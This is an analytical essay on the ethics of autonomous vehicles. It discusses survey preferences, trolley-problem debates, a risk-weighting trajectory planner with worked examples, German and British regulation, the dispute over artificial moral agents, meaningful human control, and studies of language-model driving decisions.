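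Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless", and Savulescu and colleagues reply that ethical theories can't replace it because the theories conflict. They admit they have no method for cases where some theories support a common preference and others reject it, but they suggest giving more weight to theories that fit public opinion better. Public preferences would then help determine which theories are used to judge those same preferences. Some circularity is part of any reflective equilibrium, and it does the least harm when many theories agree, as they do about sparing women over men.

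### What each use of a survey permits

The same survey answers can play several roles, and a designer needs a different justification for each.

| Role | What has to be true first | What a designer may then do | What she may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A legitimate body called the vote, the people affected could take part, and rights limit the result | Adopt the winning rule as the authorised one | Claim that winning made it right |
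| Evidence | The answers are informed and stable, and nobody has traced them to prejudice | Become more confident in a rule, or re-examine a principle that conflicts with the answers | Copy the answers into the car |
| Factual premises | A defensible principle makes the fact relevant | Put the fact into the test and follow the verdict | Let the survey choose the principle |
| Forecasts of acceptance | The questions predict what people will actually do | Choose between permissible rules, and prepare explanations | Adopt a wrongful rule because it will sell |
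| Test cases | People have examined the cases and agree on the answers for good reasons | Run the car's software on them and investigate each mismatch | Treat the percentage of matches as a moral score |

People's preferences are probably easiest to use as test cases. Savulescu and colleagues want people to collect the choices that cars actually make and audit them against the best ethical theories. The audit could sensibly start with scenarios on which the public and the theories agree. If the software sacrificed a person to save a cat, its engineers would know something had gone wrong, even if they couldn't say which ethical theory was correct.

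Suppose, as before, that nine in ten survey respondents say a car should squeeze past the cyclist. The survey was not a vote, so its result doesn't have a vote's authority. It is also poor evidence that the pass is right if most respondents were imagining themselves as passengers, though it might correctly predict complaints when cars hang back. A designer who wants to know whether the pass is right would learn more from a survey asking cyclists whether close passes make them swerve or give up cycling on that road.

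## Where do moral choices arise in driving, and how can a vehicle make them?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks the ethics of driverless cars lies mostly in ordinary driving situations, and that researchers have paid too much attention to crashes in which someone is bound to die. Suppose a parked van hides part of a pedestrian crossing from an approaching driverless car. Somebody may be about to step out, though usually nobody is. The car could crawl past, which would annoy its passenger and the drivers behind, or slow down slightly and rely on its brakes.

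### Ordinary driving or crash dilemmas?

Human drivers judge by feel how much to slow down at a hidden crossing, and one reasonable driver's habits make little difference overall. Himmelreich points out that engineers have to specify what "slow down" means, and that their answer then applies to every car in the fleet. Suppose a company gives 1.5 million rides a month, each ride passes ten hidden crossings, and a more cautious approach adds two seconds at each. If the extra caution cuts the chance of hitting someone at a crossing from 2 in ten million to 1 in ten million, it adds about 8,300 hours a month to passengers' travel time and prevents three collisions every two months. The company's cars pass ten million hidden crossings in about three weeks, which would take a driver who passed ten a day more than 2,700 years. Its engineers are therefore setting a policy on how much delay to accept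 for pedestrians' safety.

Himmelreich also doubts that the usual crash dilemmas could happen. They require a car that can't avoid a crash but can still choose whom to harm. If the car is going slowly enough to choose, hitting a wall will probably injure its passenger rather than kill her, so the pedestrian it would otherwise hit has more at stake. If it is going fast enough for the wall to kill her, it probably has too little control to choose.

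The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the dilemmas. He mentions a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, so that the car must either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. The bus brings much of the danger with it, so the car could be going quite slowly, which weakens Himmelreich's argument about speed. But Keeling's main reply is that dilemmas can be useful even if they never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law,

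*PV* = *nRT*

which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well what real gases do.

In the same way, Keeling thinks simplified cases can show which features of an act matter morally. In one case, a trolley's brakes fail and its driver can steer away from five workmen towards one. In another, a surgeon can kill one patient and use his organs to save five. Most people think the driver may steer, but hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may kill. If causing the least harm were all that mattered, both acts would be right. Keeling uses these cases against de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. The cases don't refute them, because they didn't claim that nothing else matters.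 The cases do count against programming a car simply to cause the least harm.

The comparison with gases is imperfect because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can measure how far a principle drawn from simplified cases goes wrong on a real road. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that moral and legal responsibilities are distributed differently on the road, so even if we should divert the trolley, a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. If he is right, applying a sound verdict about trolleys to cars gives the wrong answer.

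### Does risk change the moral question?

Critics of crash dilemmas also object that they leave out risk. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about what might happen is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk, which recommends the act with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an act = Σ *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ)

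Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, such as "a pedestrian steps out". The car assigns that possibility a probability, *cr*(ωᵢ), and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome if the car acted that way in that world. Keeling says crash dilemmas help us work out *u*. We need to know how bad it is to kill someone, compared with letting someone die, before we can multiply that badness by a probability.

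This answer is good but incomplete, because people also care about how a manoeuvre divides risk, and cases where the outcomes are certain can't raise that issue. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a cyclist nearly all of the danger, another splits it evenly between the cyclist and the passenger, and in either case at most one of them will get hurt. Someone might prefer the even split because she thinks it is unfair for one person to bear nearly all of the danger, even if she doesn't think any of the possible outcomes is better than another. Keeling's formula could accommodate her view, since he defines outcomes broadly enough to include the fact that someone faced an unfair risk. But he would still need cases that involve risk to find out whether she is right.

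Keeling accepts one objection, that cars can't follow the complete crash algorithms some philosophers have proposed. Derek Leben's, for example, picks the act that gives the person least likely to survive the best possible chance. Keeling's reasons are that cars won't have exact information about how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive, and that many cars use neural networks that don't apply explicit rules. He wants philosophers to explain what matters in a crash and leave engineers to work out how to respect it. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that philosophers still disagree about whether the trolley comparison helps. Philosophers can use both ordinary driving, which shows which decisions engineers have to make, and artificial crashes, which can expose a fault in the principle behind those decisions.

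### A planner that divides risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that makes the division of risk explicit. For each path it considers, the planner estimates a risk for every road user it has detected:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if the collision happens

A neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability of a collision at each moment. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible injury. The planner works it out from the sudden change in speed that the collision would cause. For road user A, hit by B, this is

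Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,800 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by 1.5. A second formula, fitted to American crash records, converts this change into a chance of serious injury. It has one version for people inside vehicles and another for people on foot or on bicycles. The planner ignores damage to property, and it deliberately ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics.

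The danger from one road user changes from moment to moment, and the planner takes the highest value of probability times harm along the path as the risk. It then applies five principles:

- **Maximum acceptable risk.** The planner rejects any path that exceeds a set limit, unless every available path does.
- **Least total risk.** *J*_B is the average risk across all road users, so a lower figure means less danger overall.
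- **Equal treatment.** *J*_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Priority for the worst-off.** *J*_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues take this idea from John Rawls's theory of justice.
- **Responsibility.** *J*_R reduces the weight given to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger.

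The last four make up the cost of a path's risks:

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

Each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose. The planner normally adds terms for delay and discomfort. If no acceptable path is left, it drops both terms and compares paths by risk alone.

The limit matters most in ordinary driving. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car behind some cyclists. Overtaking them would exceed the limit but staying behind would not, so the car stays behind, however late its passenger is.

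### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. Manoeuvre A gives the cyclist a risk of 0.004 and the passenger a risk of 0.001, while manoeuvre B gives each of them a risk of 0.003. These numbers are invented and far too high for a real road. If every collision did the greatest possible harm, a thousand passes would hurt, on average, four cyclists and one passenger under A, and three of each under B. The table adds a third manoeuvre, C. For now, the worst-off person in the table is the one with the largest risk.

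| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Average risk | **0.0025** | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Difference between the two | 0.003 | **0** | **0** |
| Largest single risk | 0.004 | **0.003** | 0.004 |
| Sum of the last three rows | 0.0095 | **0.006** | 0.008 |

Minimising total risk favours A over B, while equality and priority for the worst-off favour B. With equal weights, the car chooses B. It would choose A only if the engineers gave total risk more than eight times the weight of each of the other two. The engineers could also determine the choice by setting the limit. A limit of 0.0035 rules out A but allows B, while 0.0025 rules out both, so the car has to wait behind the cyclist if waiting is safe enough.

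The case for B is that the passenger gains from the overtaking and the cyclist doesn't, so the cyclist shouldn't bear four times the passenger's risk. The case for A is that B hurts one more person in every thousand passes. Most people would probably accept some increase in total risk for the sake of fairness, but the formula doesn't determine how much.

Manoeuvre C exposes a fault in the equality principle. It is worse than A for the passenger and no better for the cyclist, so nobody has a reason to want it. But it ranks above A overall when the weights are equal, so a car that couldn't do B would choose C. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that concern for equality alone can favour making one person worse off without helping anybody. With two road users, engineers can avoid the problem by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

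The priority for the worst-off in the published planner also differs from the one in the table, because it depends on the size of a harm and not its probability. Suppose the cyclist's risk under A is a 1 in 200 chance of a harm of 0.8, and the passenger's risk under B is a 1 in 300 chance of a harm of 0.9, from hitting a lorry head-on. If no other possible harm is greater, the published principle favours A, although the largest single risk is smaller under B. Because harms are also much larger numbers than risks, Geisslinger and colleagues shrink the greatest harm by raising it to a power, γ. The cyclist's possible harm would add 0.8 to the cost of A if γ were 1, two hundred times her risk, but only about 0.004 if γ were 25. An engineer who adjusts γ to make the numbers comparable therefore also decides how much an unlikely disaster counts.

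### Who is responsible for the danger?

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. Drivers of heavy vehicles bear a little responsibility however they drive, because their vehicles put others in more danger. A driver who could run into the vehicle in front is responsible for keeping back. People who break traffic rules are responsible for collisions that happen where they couldn't legally have been. The planner applies this last test by mapping the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a pedestrian runs out against the signal, a collision in the road would fall outside her area, so the car gives her risk less weight.

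The amount of responsibility, *r*, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that everyone's safety counts for something. The published formula doesn't fully achieve this, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the reduction for responsibility. With two road users and an *r* above 0.5, these two terms together would fall as the responsible person's danger rose, which would reward the planner for endangering her. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, and dividing both terms by the same number would fix the formula.

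A harder problem is that a map of legal movements is of little help in judging blame. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone may run into the road out of carelessness or because an attacker is chasing him. A child who runs after a ball also breaks the rules, but few people would think her life should count for less as a result. To make an exception for her, the software would have to use her age, which the planner deliberately leaves out.

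### The results of 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from American, European and Chinese roads. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted all its principles equally, the selfish planner minimised the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk.

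Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison covered only the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car faced about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users faced considerably less. The risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the risk to the car's occupants rose, but pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks because collisions hurt them more.

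These figures are encouraging, but some improvement was to be expected because they come from the same risk model that the planner was optimising. The simulated collisions, a more independent test, broadly agreed with the risk figures, but the ethical planner's advantage over the selfish one was much less clear for people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of collisions. The team didn't test the responsibility principle, because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

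Keeling's unrealistic crash dilemmas can also reveal a fault that the simulations couldn't. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and people will die. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but save them. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, because killing someone is morally different from letting others die. The planner would probably brake too, but only because it leaves out the danger to the crowd. As Geisslinger and colleagues describe it, the planner calculates only collisions that involve the car itself. This is moral performance without moral competence, and in other situations the same omission would lead the car to do wrong. For example, if the car pulled out and a lorry driver swerved to avoid it and hit a cyclist, the planner wouldn't have counted the risk to the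 cyclist. The simulations couldn't show this because their other drivers never react to the car.

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) keeps the earlier approach of assigning a risk to each road user but uses a different network to predict their movements. Better predictions make the risk estimates more accurate without changing how the planner weighs them. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead proposes judging a car's possible paths by how well they fit human reasons. This may be easier to explain to a cyclist than a weighted sum of risks, but someone still has to decide which reasons count and how much.

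Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend any particular weights or limit. They want society to agree on them and plan to start by asking road users what they prefer. The problems with using preferences this way apply here too, but governments have already restricted what a designer may choose.

### Germany's rules

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued its code in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote its opening principles in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. These principles make safety for all road users the primary purpose of automated driving and rule out licensing a system unless it is expected at least to reduce harm. The code includes the rules on reducing injuries and offsetting victims mentioned earlier, and it also forbids distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age or gender, in unavoidable accidents.

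The code was only advice, but Germany followed it with a law on autonomous driving in 2021. The bill for that law, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- If harm to one thing or another is unavoidable, it must take account of how important each is, with human life as the highest priority.
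- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not weight those lives by personal features.

The bill also covers a situation like the fallen branch beside a solid centre line. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a safe state, which would normally mean stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be elsewhere, and waits for approval. Nobody can list every exception to a traffic rule, so the German bill lets a person decide when to make one. But the car must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor orders, and refuse it if it would endanger somebody. Podschwadek's worry about machines that reject their instructions doesn't arise here, because the car refuses for a reason that lawmakers chose in advance.

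These cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved. The detailed procedure is in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which lawmakers amended in May 2026.

### European advice and British law

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on connected and automated vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues, who set out to turn the recommendations into software, report that the group treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and called for shared ethical principles for managing it. The group also wanted cyclists and pedestrians to be protected to a similar level as other road users. Like the German code, the recommendations aren't binding.

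British law sets a general safety standard instead of a rule for dilemmas. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The government must prepare a statement of safety principles that aims to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement, and under section 2 of the Act the government can't authorise cars until it takes effect.

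That process was still going on in 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains ten draft principles. Several describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Two concern how risk is divided. Under Principle 6, cars should reduce risk for their occupants and everyone else while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should take particular care around people such as cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

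Principle 7 is compatible with the German rule, though it may look like the kind of distinction the rule forbids. A car that gives a child more room because she is more likely to wobble uses her age to estimate the danger. The rule clearly forbids only using age to decide whose life matters more, as a car would if it hit an old man to spare the child. The rule's implications for harm estimates are less clear. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision, so a planner that allowed for this would give him more protection in a dilemma. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the question by leaving age out.

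The Department for Transport preferred to test for behaviours that people associate with careful driving. A planned United Nations regulation, which the department expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted, uses a similar standard. The department decided against a numerical safety target because it expected British fleets to be too small at first to provide enough data, it saw no good benchmark to compare them with, and collision figures arrive only after officials have authorised a car.

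These are sensible reasons, but a planner that limits acceptable risk needs a number, and the company still has to choose it. An engineer can't work out from "careful and competent" whether the limit for overtaking a cyclist should be 0.0035 or 0.0025. Principle 6 doesn't settle the choice between A and B either. If careful human drivers already expose the cyclist to a risk of 0.005, both manoeuvres make her safer, and A could satisfy the principle even though she bears four times the passenger's risk.

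### Which survey preferences may a designer use?

The table compares the main survey preferences with the German rules and the British draft. The entries for Britain are interpretations, since the draft doesn't discuss crash dilemmas.

| Survey preference | Germany | Britain (draft of June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Save humans over animals | Required | Consistent with the draft |
| Save more people | A general aim of fewer injuries is allowed, but offsetting victims is not | Fits the aim of minimising harm |
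| Save the young | Forbidden | Conflicts with Principle 6 if it adds to older people's risk |
| Save women, the fit or people of higher status | Forbidden | Conflicts with Principle 6 if it adds to other groups' risk |
| Save people who obey the law | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered |
| Protect the car's own passengers | The commission forbids sacrificing uninvolved people | Conflicts with Principle 6 if it adds disproportionately to other people's risk |

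A German designer can't use the preference for sparing the young, however many people share it. This is the most important exclusion, because that preference was among the strongest in the Moral Machine. Excluding the preferences for women, the fit and people of higher status matters less, because people mostly gave those up when they could ask for equal treatment. The preference for sparing the law-abiding is harder to classify. Crossing against a signal is an action, not a personal feature like age, so the German rule may allow a planner to count it, as the responsibility principle does.

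A designer could also break the spirit of these rules without consulting a survey. Himmelreich cites research showing that human drivers' willingness to give way at crossings varies with the pedestrian's age and race, and a network trained on their driving could learn the same bias. He also notes that American courts award more compensation for the death of someone with a higher income, which gives companies a reason to make their cars drive more carefully in rich districts. The German ban on weighting lives applies only when danger to life is unavoidable, so it doesn't cover a car that routinely brakes a little later for some pedestrians than for others. Principle 6 could cover it, but inspectors would have to compare how the car treats different groups over thousands of crossings at which nobody gets hurt.

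## Does an autonomous vehicle need to be a moral agent?

A driverless car comes round a bend and finds a motorcyclist lying injured in its lane. A police officer kneeling beside him waves the car across the solid centre line. Suppose no engineer anticipated this situation. To do the right thing, the car has to take her wave as permission to cross the line, pass slowly with plenty of room because the man can't move, and ignore her if a lorry is coming that she hasn't seen. Most decent drivers would manage this without having met the situation before. Would a car have to be a moral agent to manage it?

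### Letting the designer do the moral reasoning

Hooker and Kim think that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, but they don't claim that anyone can or should build one. In the meantime, they say, we can build ethical machines by applying ethical principles to the designer instead of the machine. One of their examples is a nursing-home robot that offers patients their medicine and tells the nurses if someone refuses it. Suppose a patient refuses and still plans to go out, even though she becomes disoriented without the medicine and nurses keep disoriented patients indoors. If the robot reports her, it interferes with her plan and so violates her autonomy. Hooker and Kim would therefore have the robot report only patients who agreed to this policy when they moved in. The robot never weighs a patient's safety against her freedom, because the people who wrote and accepted the policy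 have already done so.

A car's designer can similarly prepare for the motorcyclist without having thought of him, by giving the car general rules: a police signal outranks a road marking, a person on the ground needs extra room, and an oncoming vehicle is a reason to stay out of its lane. Rules like these can combine in situations nobody listed, as the robot's rules did at the bridge.

She can also test her rules before any accident happens. Suppose she tells the car to stop whenever it can't interpret a scene, so that it doesn't hurt anyone. If every car that couldn't interpret this scene stopped beside the motorcyclist, the queue would block his ambulance. The instruction was meant to protect people like him, so it fails the generalization principle. She would have to change it so that the car stops only where other vehicles can get past.

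The designer can do her moral reasoning in advance, but the car still has to identify the morally relevant facts as it drives. Good rules don't help if it doesn't recognise a kneeling woman's raised arm as a police signal. Waymo's November recalls covered a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, and presumably nobody at the company believed that cars should ignore the police.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

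In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) see no good reason to build a machine that reasons about morality, even if engineers could. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building one and reject them all. Formosa and Ryan reply to each objection in *Making Moral Machines*.

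| Reason for building moral machines | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection | Formosa and Ryan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will inevitably face moral situations | A machine can work in such a situation and leave the moral decisions to people | In an emergency, a car has no time to consult anyone |
| They would do less harm | Lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, so the solution is safety | Safety doesn't determine whose safety comes first |
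| Complex machines are unpredictable | People can restrict where the machines operate | Restricting cars enough would cost lives |
| The public would trust them | We rely on machines but don't trust them, and it is odd to expect trust in something unpredictable | We can trust a machine whose principles we understand, though moral reasoning may make it less predictable |
| They could refuse immoral requests | A car that won't start for a drinker could trap a woman fleeing violence | A car that could consider her situation would do better than one that couldn't |
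| They could be more moral than people | This assumes a known standard of moral truth, and people might lose their own moral skills | In a split second a person acts on instinct, while a car may have time to weigh the considerations |
| Building them would teach us about morality | People don't reason by ethical theories, so psychology would teach us more | Programs can uncover principles implicit in experts' judgments |

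Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises the phone operator, who makes the decisions. The police officer at the roadside might seem to have the same role as the operator. She has decided that traffic should cross the line, so the car only has to cross it safely.

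Her wave doesn't determine how much room the car leaves, though. Moving further from the motorcyclist reduces the danger to him, but it brings the car closer to oncoming traffic and increases the danger to the passenger and other drivers. Operating a lift door with a sensor doesn't involve balancing one person's safety against another's. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the designer made this trade-off when setting the car's weights. Their position on cars would then be close to Hooker and Kim's advice for the present.

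Policy already restricts where machines operate, as they suggest. Germany limits driverless cars to approved areas, and California barred Waymo's from its freeways. Formosa and Ryan discuss a stricter version that Robbins calls "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, where it can't hit anyone. Cars would need special zones with machine-readable signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down or an animal could get in. They are right about total separation, but partial restrictions can still reduce the number of surprises while engineers learn what the cars can handle.

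Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but they would let academics keep studying them. The moratorium would not affect a robotaxi company that claimed only that its cars were safe, even if their planner divided risk unfairly.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, see more value in the project but describe four risks. A moral machine could fail or be corrupted, it could push aside other people's values, it might become a moral patient, and people who relied on it could lose some of their own moral agency. The first risk applies to the roadside case, because a car that will break a traffic rule for a good reason is easier to trick. Someone in a fake uniform could direct it into a dead end. The second risk can arise even if no car in a fleet is a moral agent, since one company's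 weights replace the different habits of thousands of drivers.

### When safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe. They think a machine may need moral capacities of its own in three kinds of situation, if leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate:

- Doing nothing would allow someone to come to harm.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
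- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a person's autonomy.

The motorcyclist's accident could involve all three. If the car arrives before the police, it could drive round him safely, but a decent driver would stop, switch on the hazard lights and call an ambulance. When the car passes him, it has to divide risk between him and other people. If its passenger is a nurse who wants to get out and help, keeping the doors locked would be safest for her, but whether to get out is her decision.

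Now that someone has described these problems, an engineer could write a rule for each of them. Formosa and Ryan's argument therefore depends on the cases that nobody has described. They also discuss a patient who refuses medicine, and cite EthEl, a program by Anderson and Anderson that weighs the possible harm against respect for her choice. Hooker and Kim's robot does not need to weigh these because the patient consented in advance. That works in a nursing home, where the staff know the patients, but the car company has no such agreement with the motorcyclist its car is about to pass.

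Formosa and Ryan require little of a moral agent. They imagine a car in an unavoidable crash that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because this maximises happiness and maximising happiness is right. They consider this simplistic, but they count the car as an explicit ethical agent with a very narrow range and think engineers could probably build it now. But a car that only minimised the number of people it hit would move in exactly the same way, so the part about happiness might be just a label in the code. By this standard, the risk-dividing planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, which has separate formulas for equality and for the worst-off, is probably an explicit ethical agent too.

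In a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the machine ethicists Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) use the term even more broadly. They count machines that are only implicitly ethical as artificial moral agents, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins's safe robot would already be one. Much of this dispute is therefore about which machines to call artificial moral agents. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues surveyed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan openly favoured developing such machines, while two papers opposed it and seven took neither side.

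In the roadside case, the car has to respond to a combination of officer, injured man and lorry that nobody planned for. It can do that without feeling remorse, deserving praise or being able to reject its makers' goals. The case therefore supports Formosa and Ryan's view that some moral sensitivity has to be in the car, but it doesn't show that the car has to be a moral agent in Sparks's or Podschwadek's fuller sense.

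### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard called meaningful human control, which a machine could meet without being an agent. Its tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. Its tracing condition requires that behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who helps design or use the system, and who understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

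This kind of control doesn't require anyone to be at the wheel. The officer wants traffic to keep moving without hurting anybody. A car tracks her reasons if it crosses the line when she waves. It also tracks them if it waits because of a lorry she hasn't noticed, since she wouldn't want it to cross then. A car that crossed whenever she waved would track them less well. Conversely, a person can hold the steering wheel of a partly automated car and have little meaningful control, because he has no idea what the software will do next.

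The idea came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that the tracking condition is also a suitable basis for guidelines on routine driving, because it adapts to the situation more easily than a fixed framework such as utilitarianism. The drawback of this flexibility is that the condition doesn't specify which reasons are relevant or how much each one counts. The passenger wants to get home, the officer wants the road clear, and lawmakers had their own reasons for the solid line. Someone has to decide how to weigh these reasons and which ones to exclude, since a car could also respond perfectly to the reasons of a bank robber.

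Tracing raises a different problem. An engineer who wrote a rule about police signals can say what the rule does, but perhaps nobody can predict what a network trained on millions of miles of driving will do when an officer is kneeling. If so, the company can't meet the tracing condition just by naming someone to take the blame. It would have to test the network until somebody understood its behaviour well enough to answer for it, or keep the car away from places where nobody did.

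### Do driving systems track human reasons?

Researchers have begun to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving-simulator study of people overtaking on a two-lane road in a partly automated car. The car controlled its own speed, while the driver and software steered either together (haptic shared control) or in turns (traded control). The researchers combined measurements of what drivers did with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Comparing these measures is useful because a driver can feel in control when he isn't. But a robotaxi has no driver to ask, so researchers have to test its responses to reasons more directly.

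Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, did this with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They adapted a real case in which a Tesla running driver-assistance software followed a cyclist for a long time because overtaking across double solid lines was prohibited, although the opposite lane was visibly empty. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking. Suryana and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions a simulated view of the road and a written description that included speeds and distances. The models had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

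In the initial tests, the car had already followed the cyclist for 24 seconds. The researchers assumed that a cyclist becomes uncomfortable after 10 seconds and a driver becomes impatient after 15, so there were reasons to pass as well as a legal reason not to. They asked each model whether to pass, with and without a written policy covering 13 kinds of reasons, such as efficiency, fairness and obedience to rules. The policy always put avoiding physical harm first. They repeated each test 30 times because the same model can answer differently each time. They then varied the situation, for instance by changing how soon an oncoming vehicle would arrive or whether another car was waiting behind.

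The written reasons significantly shifted the models' decisions towards the experts' recommendation, but the models responded more to some changes in the situation than to others. Suryana and colleagues tested whether reasons changed the decision, which is better evidence than a good explanation would be. However, for the later tests they used the model and prompting method that had agreed with the experts most often when given the reasons, so some of the agreement came from that selection. The written description also included much of what the models would otherwise have had to notice, whereas a car that met the motorcyclist would have to notice his condition for itself. Snoswell and colleagues make the same complaint about moral tests in general.

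The experts' recommendation isn't a neutral standard either. A model that tracked their reasons would cross the double line, while the German bill would require a driverless car to stop and get a supervisor's approval first. Suryana and colleagues report that when a car has separate perception and planning software, engineers can specify whose reasons count and pick the path that best fits those reasons. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* proposes an evaluation of this general kind. Engineers can't do this in the same way with a single network that turns camera images directly into a decision, so Suryana and colleagues' method examines only the network's inputs and outputs.

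### Cars that write down their reasons

Some driving models now produce an explanation before they move. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one from Nvidia, the chip maker, which built it for rare and dangerous situations where models trained to imitate drivers tend to fail. The model processes four things in a fixed order:

camera images → the car's own recent motion → written reasoning → planned path

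The written reasoning can influence the path because each part can depend on everything before it. The path covers about six seconds, and the whole calculation takes 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough that Nvidia has tested the model on real roads.

To train it, Nvidia built a collection of explanations called the Chain of Causation dataset, using both people and automatic labelling. Each explanation has to connect something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. An invented example is "slow down because the cyclist ahead is moving into the lane". Nvidia criticises earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious and for superficial causes such as sunny weather. Some also referred to events later in the video, which the car couldn't have known about. After training the model on the new explanations, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning that another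 AI model judged to be good and for paths that matched the reasoning.

Nvidia reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The reinforcement learning improved the match between reasoning and action by 37%. These are Nvidia's own results, but they suggest that training a model to explain its driving can make it drive better.

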